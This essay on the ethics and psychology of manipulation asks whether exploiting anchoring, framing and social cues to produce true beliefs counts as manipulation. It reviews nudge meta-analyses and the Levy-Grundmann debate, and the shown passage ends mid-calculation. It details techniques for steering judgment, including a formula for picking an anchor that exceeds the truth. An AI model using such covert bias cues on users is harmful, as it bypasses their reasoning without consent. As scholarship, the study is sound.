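# Exploiting cognitive biases to produce true beliefs, and whether that is manipulation

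## What the question asks, and three cases to test answers on

Manipulation is influence that works neither by force nor by open argument alone. In *An Elusive Concept*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) traces the psychological sense of the English word to 1828 and finds that philosophers began writing papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Interest grew after Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge" in 2008, a way of presenting options that steers people while leaving every option open. Writing on nudges has mostly concerned choices, and a standard example of manipulation, Iago's treatment of Othello, ends in a false belief and a murder. But the same techniques can lead a person to a true belief. Philosophers disagree about whether doing this on purpose is manipulation and whether it is wrong. The answer matters to doctors, teachers and public health offices, and now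 to companies that build AI tutors and fact-checkers.

The techniques in question rely on cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1972. They argued that people judging under uncertainty use mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which save effort but sometimes produce errors in a predictable direction. In one well-known problem, most people who read about Linda, a woman with a strong concern for social justice, rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". Probability theory rules this out, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

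The definition has to mention a standard because critics, above all the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, hold that many such shortcuts work well on the problems people actually face. Someone who takes "bank teller" in the Linda problem to mean "bank teller and not a feminist" may be following the ordinary rules of conversation rather than making a mistake.

Three biases matter most here. Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, so a seller who opens with a high asking price can expect a higher final offer. Framing is the effect of wording when the facts stay the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear of a 90% survival rate than if they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Social proof is the tendency to take what other people do or believe as a guide, as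 when a visitor to an unfamiliar town picks a full restaurant over an empty one. The psychologist Robert Cialdini counted social norms among the key influences on individual choice, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025). A bias cue is an anchor, frame or social cue that someone picks because it predictably moves judgment.

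### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Cohen characterizes manipulation by comparing it with rational persuasion, coercion and deception. If exploiting a bias to produce a true belief were clearly one of these three, there would be little left to argue about.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of whether an AI model can change people's beliefs and behaviour, describes rational persuasion as offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. On this account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experts who also require the persuader to be honest and the listener to authentically endorse the new belief. A cue that exploits a bias does not obviously meet these conditions. For example, "90% survive"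 contains no more evidence in favour of an operation than "10% die". If switching from one to the other changes a patient's mind, the stated facts did not cause the change, though the speaker's choice of wording may itself tell the patient something.

Coercion narrows a person's options by force or threat. Manipulation leaves the options alone and, in a phrase Cohen takes from Joseph Raz, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Some philosophers nevertheless place the two on a single scale of pressure, with manipulation somewhere below coercion. That scale fits nagging and emotional blackmail, but it fits bias cues poorly. Cohen gives the example of a speaker who mentions her favoured option first because she knows that order affects choice. She exploits a bias without putting anyone under pressure. Social cues come closest to being an exception, since warning someone that their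 friends will be scornful is peer pressure, though merely reporting what other people believe carries no such threat.

Deception looks like the more natural charge. According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a speaker who causes no false belief has not deceived anyone, whatever they intended. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta believes his comrade is hiding with cousins but tells his captors that the man is in the cemetery. By chance, he is there. Ibbieta has lied, on the traditional definition of lying, but he has not deceived his captors about where his comrade is.

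True statements can deceive. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a reply a palter. So a speaker cannot answer a charge of deception just by pointing out that every word was accurate. When a bias cue leads someone to the truth, the charge fails because the resulting belief is accurate.

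Philosophers dispute whether preventing a person from acquiring a true belief also counts as deception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy abstract for the same entry notes. Even if it does, a cue that supplies a true belief does the opposite. The charge of deception is more plausible when the listener ends up right about the subject but wrong about the speaker, thinking for instance that the speaker picked a number at random. If the speaker meant to produce that error, the speaker deceived the listener about how the number was chosen. However, Cohen observes that no universal norm requires people to disclose their intentions, and that concealing them often deceives nobody.

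An influence can look manipulative without involving deception. Cohen's example is a person who isn't in a hurry but wants to jump the queue for a copier. A request works much better with a reason than without one. Researchers found that "because I have to make some copies" worked as well as "because I'm in a rush", though needing to make copies is no reason for going first. The person gets the favour by offering something that only looks like a reason, without saying anything false. Recent work on AI uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include such tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it by the exploitation of vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) by the structured activation of predictable inferential shortcuts. Neither definition requires the resulting belief to be false.

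An influence may fall outside persuasion, coercion and deception without being manipulation. People smile at clerks and dress up for job interviews to create an impression that no argument supports, and Cohen notes that nobody normally considers this manipulative. Calling bias cues manipulative therefore requires a positive account of manipulation.

### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

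The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation separates the identification question (which influences count as manipulation?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. Suppose a philosopher counts every influence except rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Then it would always be wrong to influence someone by any other means, even by smiling at them. Few people would accept that, so the philosopher would have to revise either the definition or the moral claim.

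The entry tests the moral claim on the case of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he acts wrongly even though he saves many lives. If it is *pro tanto* wrong, the manipulation always counts against what he does, but the lives he saves can outweigh it. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, there is a presumption against it, which may lapse altogether in a case like this one. The last two views both let the interrogator go ahead. But if an equally effective, non-manipulative method is available, he has a moral reason to switch to it on the *pro tanto* view, and none on the *prima facie* view once the presumption has lapsed.

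"It is manipulation, but permissible" is therefore a coherent answer, and most philosophers leave room for it because they don't define manipulation as wrong. Akbulut and colleagues come closer to defining it that way. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably and hold that manipulation always involves a process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's deliberation, but may or may not lead to a harmful outcome. On their usage no manipulation is harmless, although someone could still argue that the benefit outweighs the harm.

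A benefit to the target does not settle the evaluation question either. Hardly any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since many people find even well-meant nudges objectionable. An influence that is not manipulation might also be wrong on other grounds, for example as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people form beliefs, without their consent, in order to improve those beliefs. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that even wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. If she is right, answering the identification question settles much less than it appears to.

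### Three cases

In case A, a student has to estimate a quantity whose correct value is 100, and her first guess is far too low. Her tutor asks, "Is it more or less than 175?" He chose 175 because he expected the number to raise her next estimate. It does, and she settles on 100.

In case B, a health service tells patients that 999 in 1,000 people who receive a treatment have no severe side effects. It could have stated the same fact by saying that 1 in 1,000 has severe side effects. The service picks the first wording because it expects more patients to conclude that the treatment is safe, and they do.

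In case C, a fact-checker wants a reader to accept a true claim that he doubts. She tells him, correctly, that most people in his town accept it, and he comes to believe it.

All three speakers know the truth and want the listener to believe it. Each chooses a cue because it will influence the listener, who does not know why the speaker chose it. Nobody says anything false (the tutor asserts nothing), and each listener ends up with a correct belief.

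The cases also assume that the speakers have nothing else to gain, because ulterior motives can make even a good argument manipulative, as an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin suggests. James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes that without God he would have no reason to go on living. James presents the strongest arguments against God's existence; Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques made no error in reasoning, yet Cohen agrees with Gorin that James manipulated him. Since the tutor, the health service and the fact-checker have no such motives, any objection to them has to concern the cue or the decision to use one. The cases also assume that the speakers choose the cue deliberately, which sets aside the dispute about whether an algorithm with no intentions of its own can manipulate anyone.

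The cases differ in what else the speaker could have done. The tutor could have shown the student how to work out the answer, and the fact-checker could have presented the evidence for the claim. The health service has no such alternative, because it must word the risk somehow, and if it gives both figures it must put one of them first. Some defenders of nudging infer from the fact that some frame is unavoidable that choosing one deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with the example of a crowded subway car, in which passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The bump he planned is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable. But the example does not show that a well-meant frame is as bad as a shove, and the health service, unlike Jones, is trying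 to help.

Case B also assumes that "safe" is the correct conclusion for the treatment and patients it describes. In *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, Piedrahita and Vermaire compare two true descriptions of the same hundred surgical patients, "ninety are still alive after five years" and "ten are dead within five years". They suggest that the first may leave a patient thinking the operation is safe and the second may leave him thinking it is dangerous. "Safe" and "dangerous" are judgments about how much risk is too much, and a one-in-a-thousand risk can be acceptable for a cancer drug but unacceptable for a cold remedy.

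### The disputed cell

A belief can be true or false, and a person can reach it through reasons or through a bias. That gives four combinations.

| | Reached through reasons | Reached through a bias |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | Ordinary rational persuasion | Cases A, B and C |
| **False belief** | Honest error, or deception if the speaker knows better | The familiar examples of manipulation by bias |

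Three of the cells cause little trouble. A teacher who proves a theorem to a class produces true beliefs through reasons, and nobody complains unless the teacher has a motive like James's. Cohen's example of a false belief reached through reasons is a grumpy man on a street corner who tells a passerby that he has no idea where the street leads, though he does know. The passerby reasons properly from bad information, but the man has lied to him, and the objection to lying covers the case whether or not "manipulation" also applies. A seller who sets a high anchor so that the buyer will overrate the goods produces a false belief through a bias, and both the process and the result are open to complaint.

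The dispute is about the remaining cell, true beliefs reached through a bias. This kind of influence produces a true belief, as rational persuasion can, but it works through a bias, as the seller's trick does. A process test classifies an influence by how it works on the person, whatever the result, so it groups the tutor's anchor with the seller's. An outcome test uses results instead, such as a true belief, a benefit or a harm, so it groups the tutor's anchor with the teacher's proof.

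The line between the two columns is open to argument. Piedrahita and Vermaire mention the possibility that nudges work as a form of testimony, by signalling what the people around us believe or prefer. If so, telling the reader in case C what his neighbours think may give him a reason after all.

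## How anchors, frames and social cues move people toward correct beliefs

To steer someone to a true belief, a bias cue has to move their judgment in the right direction and by about the right amount. Psychologists estimate these movements by showing different cues to randomly assigned groups and comparing the groups' answers. They usually report the result as Cohen's *d*, or the nearly identical Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the cue gives a higher answer than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time at *d* = 0.1 and about 71% of the time at *d* = 0.8.

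### Anchors

In a typical anchoring experiment, participants say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than some number, then estimate the quantity. In the best-known version, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

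Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone who considers whether a river is longer than 3,000 kilometres thinks of reasons it might be long, and those reasons affect the estimate.

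Neither explanation is well established. If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). In the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared. They would discard the current adjustment model, but they still expect a different adjustment model to succeed. They also cite failures to replicate a key result of Mussweiler and Strack's theory.

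A simple formula describes the size of an anchoring effect without settling its cause:

estimate = (1 − *w*) × own guess + *w* × anchor

The weight *w* is the share of the final estimate that comes from the anchor. A person with *w* = 0 ignores the anchor, and a person with *w* = 1 adopts it.

Suppose the student in case A first guesses 50, the correct value is 100, and her *w* is 0.4. If the tutor uses 100 as the anchor, her new estimate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70, which is still far too low. To bring her to 100, he has to use an anchor of 175, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 175 = 100.

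In general, the anchor that leads someone to the truth is their own guess plus (true value − own guess) / *w*. If the guess is wrong and *w* is between 0 and 1, this anchor lies beyond the true value, so steering someone to the truth with a single anchor can require showing them a wrong number. If *w* is below one half, the anchor is further from the truth than the guess it corrects. The student's anchor of 175, for example, is off by 75, although the student's own guess was off by only 50.

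The tutor also has to know the student's guess and the weight *w* she gives the anchor. Suppose he gives the anchor 175 to a whole class in which everyone has a *w* of 0.4. A student who guessed 50 moves to 100, but one who guessed 80 moves to 118, and one who already had the right answer of 100 moves to 130. The weight matters as much, since a student who starts from 50 reaches only about 81 with a *w* of 0.25 and overshoots to 125 with a *w* of 0.6.

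Researchers can estimate *w* for a group by giving half the participants a high anchor and half a low one. The participants' own guesses cancel out on average, so *w* is the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment that is 20 / 55, or about 0.36. Estimating *w* for one person is much harder. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that most tasks measure an individual's susceptibility very unreliably. A tutor who might be able to predict an anchor's average effect on students would therefore have little basis for predicting its effect on a particular student.

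Anchoring has a large effect on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 measured effects from earlier studies and reports an average of *g* = 0.825. About half of those effects compare a high anchor with a low one. The average remains large after correction for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results. But anchoring weakens or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, when people merely happen to see it, or when it measures something other than the quantity they are estimating. Interventions designed to reduce bias also weaken anchoring.

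An earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, which found that anchors had less effect on people who knew more about the subject. A tutor's anchor should therefore work best on the students who know the least. But professional experience does not remove the effect. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study of trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience, whose sentences shifted with the prosecutor's demand.

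### Frames

One common explanation of framing effects is that a positive word such as "survive" brings favourable thoughts to mind, which influence people's judgment. Another is that listeners infer something from the speaker's choice of words.

The wording in case B comes from *Framing Messages for Vaccination Supporters* (Altay and Mercier, 2020), which reports seven online experiments with 2,761 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, all of whom already favoured vaccination. The experiments tested which statements these people would find plausible, remember and pass on in conversation. Some statements gave the side-effect figures from case B, worded one way or the other. Others gave figures on medical opinion, either that 90% of medical scientists think vaccines are safe or that 10% don't.

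Altay and Mercier distinguished between whether a statement is worded positively or negatively and which side the speaker seems to be on. "Severe side effects are extremely rare" is worded negatively, since it mentions the harm, but most listeners would take the speaker to favour vaccines. In the first experiment, participants read a statement and judged whether the person who made it was for or against vaccination. According to The Communication Initiative's *Framing Messages for Vaccination Supporters*, two later experiments tested plausibility, one tested memory, two tested willingness to share, and one tested the use of the statements in arguing with someone who refuses to vaccinate.

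Participants found statements more plausible when they were worded positively, although the facts described were the same. They were also more willing to share the positive versions, and shared them more often, but did not remember them better. The speaker's apparent side made little or no difference. Altay and Mercier call the framing effects dramatic because people were very eager to share a statement in one wording and reluctant to share it in another.

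In the result most relevant to case B, participants who read positive wordings reported more favourable attitudes to vaccination afterwards. This is some evidence that the health service's choice of words would work. But a favourable attitude is not a belief that a treatment is safe, and these participants supported vaccines from the start. The experiments show that wording can strengthen a view people already hold, but not whether it can persuade a doubtful patient.

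### Social cues

Hearing what others think can influence people because they treat it as evidence or because they simply want to fit in. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. About a third of their answers followed the group. Some participants later said they had seen the right answer but had not wanted to stand out, so their beliefs had not changed. Similarly, a fact-checker who hears the reader in case C say "I suppose so" cannot be sure whether the reader has changed their mind or only wants to fit in.

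The largest experiments that measure belief have used reports of expert opinion. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes one with 10,527 participants. Before the experiment, 72% of them underestimated the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are changing the climate. Their average estimate was 85%, but the true figure is 97%. One group then read the true figure, a second group also read that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither.

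The 97% message had a substantial effect on what participants thought scientists believe (*d* = 0.47). It had far smaller effects on participants' own beliefs that the climate is changing (*d* = 0.06) and that humans are the main cause (*d* = 0.10). Worry rose slightly at most (*d* = 0.05), and the researchers found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to belief, worry or support.

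The gap between 0.47 and 0.10 matters for judging whether social cues produce true beliefs, because someone who has just read "97%" may only be repeating the number when asked how many scientists agree. Few participants seem to have accepted the claim itself because of the message. The samples may understate the effect somewhat, since 68% of participants had a university degree and educated people are more likely to accept climate change already. Still, two earlier meta-analyses cited in the article give similar figures, with *g* = 0.56 for perceived consensus and 0.09 to 0.12 for people's own attitudes.

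According to the gateway belief model, a common account of how these messages work, they first change what a person thinks experts believe, which then changes the person's own belief. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested this on psychology students, using climate change and the safety of genetically modified food. On both subjects, the messages changed how much agreement students perceived among scientists, and students who perceived more agreement were more likely to share the scientists' view. The evidence for the first step is experimental, but the evidence for the second comes from a statistical model of how perceived consensus and personal belief vary together, which is weaker evidence that one causes the other.

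In the 27-country experiment, the message corrected misperceptions more among people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, mainly because they started with lower estimates of the consensus. Among participants with the same starting estimate, those on the left tended to revise it more than those on the right. The message did not backfire among people of any political leaning.

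The fact-checker in case C reports the opinion of a town, not of scientists, and evidence on ordinary majorities is mostly about behaviour. The economist Hunt Allcott studied letters that told American households how their energy use compared with that of similar neighbours. In an experiment with more than 600,000 households, the letters reduced energy use by an average of 2%. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pools studies of health behaviour and finds that the less precise studies lean toward positive results, a common sign of publication bias. People can change their behaviour after learning what others do without changing any other belief, so neither result shows how far a lay majority would move the reader's belief.

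### What meta-analyses of nudging add

There is much more evidence on nudges in general, but it too is mainly about behaviour. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The studies measured choices and actions, such as what people ate, saved or signed up for. One of the strongest techniques was the default, an option that takes effect unless a person opts out. A default can register someone as an organ donor without affecting what they believe about organ donation. The average is therefore only indirect evidence about doxastic nudges, which make a belief more likely without forcing it and whose effect is not explained by the reasons they give.

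The average is also disputed. Small studies in the pool reported larger effects than big ones, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with different corrections. The review article *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports the results of a later analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies.

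| Reported by | Average effect (*d*) before correction | After correction for publication bias or small-study effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.31 if the bias is moderate, 0.08 if it is severe |
| Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | 0.43 | −0.01, 0.07 or 0.08, depending on the method |
| *Emotion Beyond Bias* | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |

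The corrected results are worse for frames and social cues than for nudges as a whole. Mertens and colleagues put rewording and comparisons with other people in a category they call decision information. Maier and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.00 for that category, and the data are about 34 times more likely if the true average is zero than if it isn't. Defaults belong to a different category, decision structure, where the evidence is inconclusive.

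Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of the published effects are positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, and researchers must have left most of those failures unpublished. But the data are equally consistent with few nudges backfiring, most doing almost nothing and some working well. The article calculates that effects in the intended direction average between 0.26 and 0.44, depending on the model.

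Those last figures are less encouraging than they look, because the positive half of any spread of effects centred on zero must have a positive average. A health service choosing a new frame does not know in advance whether that frame's effect will be in the positive half. On either explanation, the typical nudge has very little effect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that the raw and corrected averages are both meaningless because the studies behind them have too little in common.

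Better evidence comes from trials whose results are all on record. The philosopher Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, draws on a comparison by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units. Nudges reported in academic journals changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and those in the units' trials by 1.4. Dung concludes that nudging works much less well than ethicists have assumed, though some nudges may still have large effects. He counts this as an additional moral reason against nudging, because a weaker nudge brings smaller benefits while some objections to it, such as its lack of transparency, remain just as strong.

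Whether a nudge works may depend more on what people already want than on catching them off guard. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that people are about equally susceptible whether they decide quickly or carefully, and whether or not they are told about the nudge, but that they respond more if they already wanted the option. According to the Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article*, the psychologists Aba Szollosi, Nathan Wang-Ly and Ben Newell similarly argue that a nudge works best when the person shares the designer's goals and understanding of the problem. When the two are further apart, they recommend persuasion. By that standard, the pro-vaccination participants in Altay and Mercier's experiments were promising targets for a nudge, and the doubtful reader in case C is a poor one.

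### How long the effects last

There is little evidence on how long these effects last, especially for belief. Earlier studies cited in the 27-country article still detected an effect of consensus messages days and weeks later, but the effect was a more accurate idea of what scientists think. People who see the message again are likely to change their views less each time, because they have less to correct. Repetition can still help those who hear conflicting claims in between.

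Effects on behaviour can last longer. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that when households stop receiving home energy reports, the effect fades by only 10 to 20% a year. But those households had received repeated letters and may have formed habits. Someone who reads one sentence about his neighbours' opinions has no similar habit to sustain the belief.

Anchoring experiments usually ask for the estimate straight after the anchor, so a large average effect is weak evidence of what people will believe next week. The weighted-average formula suggests that a later anchor could shift an anchored belief. Suppose the student in case A has settled on 100 without learning how to work out the answer, and someone then asks her whether the quantity is more or less than 25. If the weight she gives the anchor is still 0.4, her estimate falls to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 25 = 70.

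## When a cue is also a reason to believe

To exploit a bias, a speaker has to influence the listener through something other than a reason. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that most nudges give people reasons, and that people respond to them as reasons. If he is right, some of the true beliefs in cases A, B and C may have been reached through reasons, like the belief produced by the teacher's proof.

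### Nudges as testimony

Critics and defenders of nudging usually share the premise that nudges bypass reasoning. Critics conclude that nudges threaten autonomy, while defenders reply that accidental features of a situation would bypass reasoning anyway. Levy rejects the premise. He counts any mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their strength, even if the process is quick and unconscious.

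Some employment contracts pay part of a new employee's salary into a retirement fund unless she opts out. Most people keep such a default. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, suggests that the employee keeps it because she takes it as a recommendation, not out of laziness, which is the usual explanation. He imagines a contract whose default puts 98% of a $60,000 salary into the fund. Anyone who read it would suspect incompetence, so people apparently expect a default to be a sensible choice. Putting an option first may also recommend it, since news programmes lead with the most important stories.

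Levy calls a recommendation of this kind higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about evidence. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Neither has found a mistake, but each now has a reason to suspect one. Agreement should raise a person's confidence, and should raise it more when more people have worked out the answer independently. By this reasoning, the fact-checker in case C gives the reader evidence when she reports what his town believes.

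Levy applies the same idea to a study of lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% of the specialists ordered one. When the researchers said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The clinical facts were the same in both conditions, so the researchers blamed a bias. Levy answers that the other doctor's decision is itself evidence that the patient needs a scan. He has a similar answer to the finding that people rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted. Someone who is temporarily worse at judging for herself has good reason to give more weight to advice.

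Nudges can still mislead. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, even where officials draw the order by lot and it carries no information about them. Levy thinks these voters are reasoning normally from a bad input, as people do when someone lies to them. If so, we should judge a nudge as we judge testimony, by asking whether it is honest and accurate.

### What a speaker's wording reveals

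Framing looks like a harder case for Levy because "90% survive" and "10% die" state the same fact, but speakers don't choose between such wordings at random. The psychologists Craig McKenzie, Shlomi Sher and their colleagues found that people tend to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it was full before and "half full" if it was empty before. A listener can therefore infer from the wording whether the cup was probably full or empty before. The psychologists call this information leakage. In another of their studies, which Levy cites, people who thought highly of a research team were more likely to describe it by its success rate than by its failure rate.

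In case B, the positive wording could be evidence that the health service considers the treatment safe. How strong that evidence is depends on how the service words its other announcements. Suppose it uses the positive wording for 90% of the treatments it considers safe and 60% of those it has doubts about. The positive wording is then 1.5 times as likely when the service considers a treatment safe as when it has doubts, so it is weak evidence of safety. If the service words every announcement positively, the wording is not evidence of safety, and a patient who knows this has no reason to be reassured by it.

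The vaccine experiments described earlier give mixed support for leakage. Altay and Mercier consider their results compatible with it. But the speaker's apparent side made little difference to participants, so the positive wordings probably did not work just by revealing which side the speaker was on.

Levy's view helps the health service and the fact-checker more than it helps the tutor. Levy counts anchors as implicit recommendations. If the student in case A takes the tutor's question as a hint, it points her to an answer near 175, but the tutor knows the answer is 100. He gets her to the truth by giving her a misleading hint and relying on her to follow it only part of the way. This might have been a harmless trick if the anchor only exploited a bias, but it comes close to deception if the anchor is a form of testimony.

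### Objections to the testimony view

The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, who thinks nudged beliefs can amount to knowledge under certain conditions, denies that most nudges work by giving reasons. In a reply to his critics, Grundmann (2021) says that Levy has to show both that a nudge could work by giving a reason and that it actually does.

In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann offers inertia as one rival explanation. Opting out takes effort, so people may keep a default without treating it as advice. He later gives the example of a supermarket that tells customers it has arranged the shelves at random. They can no longer take an eye-level shelf as a recommendation, but he expects them to still slightly prefer the products there because they are easier to reach. He also points out that politicians and doctors have long appealed for organ donors, yet far more people are donors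 where they have to opt out. If the default worked as an implicit recommendation, it should not work better than these explicit ones.

These are good objections to Levy's account of defaults, but they apply less well to belief. The patient in case B and the reader in case C have no default to leave in place, so inertia does not explain why either would adopt a new belief.

Loss aversion is a more serious problem, because it could explain case B. People give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. Grundmann considers this irrational, so a speaker who describes an option as a loss can put people off it without giving them a reason. Levy answers that the description reveals what the speaker recommends. Grundmann replies that a loss frame works just as well in a hypothetical case, where nobody is recommending anything. This reply is not decisive, because readers of a written scenario may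 take its author's wording as a clue. A better test would use frames that people come up with for themselves.

Grundmann's third example is the affect heuristic, in which people answer a hard question by consulting their feelings. A voter who cannot tell which candidate would govern best may choose the one he likes most. Levy describes this as a kind of testimony from oneself and argues that gut feelings are usually a good guide. Grundmann calls this use of "testimony" a metaphor. He says that dislike of a defendant might happen to be a reliable sign of guilt, but it is not a reason to believe the defendant guilty, because guilt cannot be inferred from it.

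Grundmann concedes more about social cues. He at first denied that the behaviour of one's peers is a reason to copy them. In his reply, he accepts that agreement among peers can be good evidence, but doubts that people treat it as evidence, since they go along with the group even when they have strong evidence against it. He cites Asch's line experiments and a study in which a picture of watching eyes made more people pay for their coffee. Neither example shows much about belief, since some of Asch's participants conformed without changing their minds, and the coffee study measured behaviour.

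Both philosophers have since made concessions. Grundmann calls his conclusion tentative and asks for more research on how nudges work. Levy, in *Response to Commentators*, admits that people sometimes make a thing prominent to criticise it, so prominence is not always a recommendation. He is also confident that a default would lose some of its force if people learned it had been set at random, but he leaves open whether it should lose all of it.

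Psychological research suggests that leakage explains part of these effects. McKenzie and his colleagues claimed only that defaults work "in part" by revealing what policymakers think. Even participants who report inferring a recommendation may be rationalising a choice that had some other cause. Similarly, anchors have less influence when they are random, as we would expect if people normally take the number as a hint. But the wheel of fortune still moved people's estimates, although they had every reason to think its numbers were random. Whatever leakage doesn't explain may still depend on exploiting a bias.

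### A definition based on proportion

The definition of a doxastic nudge that Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p* (2025), propose allows for such mixed cases. One person doxastically nudges another toward a belief if and only if:

1. she makes the belief more likely by changing something in his circumstances;
2. he keeps rational control over the belief;
3. the rational force of what she did does not explain its effect.

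The first clause covers any influence on belief that works through a person's surroundings. "Belief" here includes doubt, suspended judgment and degrees of confidence. The speaker need not intend the effect or want to help, so an advertiser can nudge people, and someone can nudge others without realizing it.

The second clause excludes brainwashing, hypnosis and direct brain stimulation. Grundmann, whose own definition has a similar clause, explains rational control as the ability to revise a belief in light of further evidence. The reader in case C still has this ability, since he could give up his new belief if someone showed him a good argument against it.

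The third clause separates nudging from giving reasons. In earlier definitions, the difference was supposed to be that nudges work through quick, shallow mental processes. Piedrahita and Vermaire object that ordinary perception is quick too. If you take a new phone out of your pocket, your friend immediately believes that you own one. She hasn't deliberated, but you have shown her excellent evidence.

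Grundmann's definition requires a nudge not to change how the person represents the facts. This requirement might exclude the phone, but Piedrahita and Vermaire argue that it would also exclude almost every nudge. Suppose a campaign hires a much-loved actor to read its advertisement. Viewers learn that a man they respect was willing to read those lines, which is weak evidence that the lines are true. But the campaign hopes his soothing voice and past roles will persuade them much more than that evidence could.

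The question is therefore whether the reason a cue gives is strong enough to account for the cue's effect. Weak reasons are easy to find, since even the iron in a car gives you some reason to eat it. Piedrahita and Vermaire, who raise this question, disagree with Grundmann's claim that mental shortcuts cannot respond to reasons. If burglaries come easily to mind, for example, that is some evidence that burglaries are common, since people encounter common events more often. They also doubt Levy's claim that people typically respond to nudges in proportion to the reasons the nudges give. They concede that if Levy's claim is true, very few influences would count as nudges.

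### Working out case C

Where beliefs can be stated as probabilities, Bayes' rule gives a formula for comparing an effect with a reason, something Piedrahita and Vermaire do not provide. A person's odds for a claim are the probability they give to its being true divided by the probability they give to its being false. Given new evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Converting the result back into a probability gives the Bayesian benchmark.

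Suppose the reader in case C starts with a belief of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7, and that most people in his town accept 60% of the true claims of this kind and 40% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60 / 40 = 1.5.

new odds = (3 / 7) × 1.5 ≈ 0.64

new probability = 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.39

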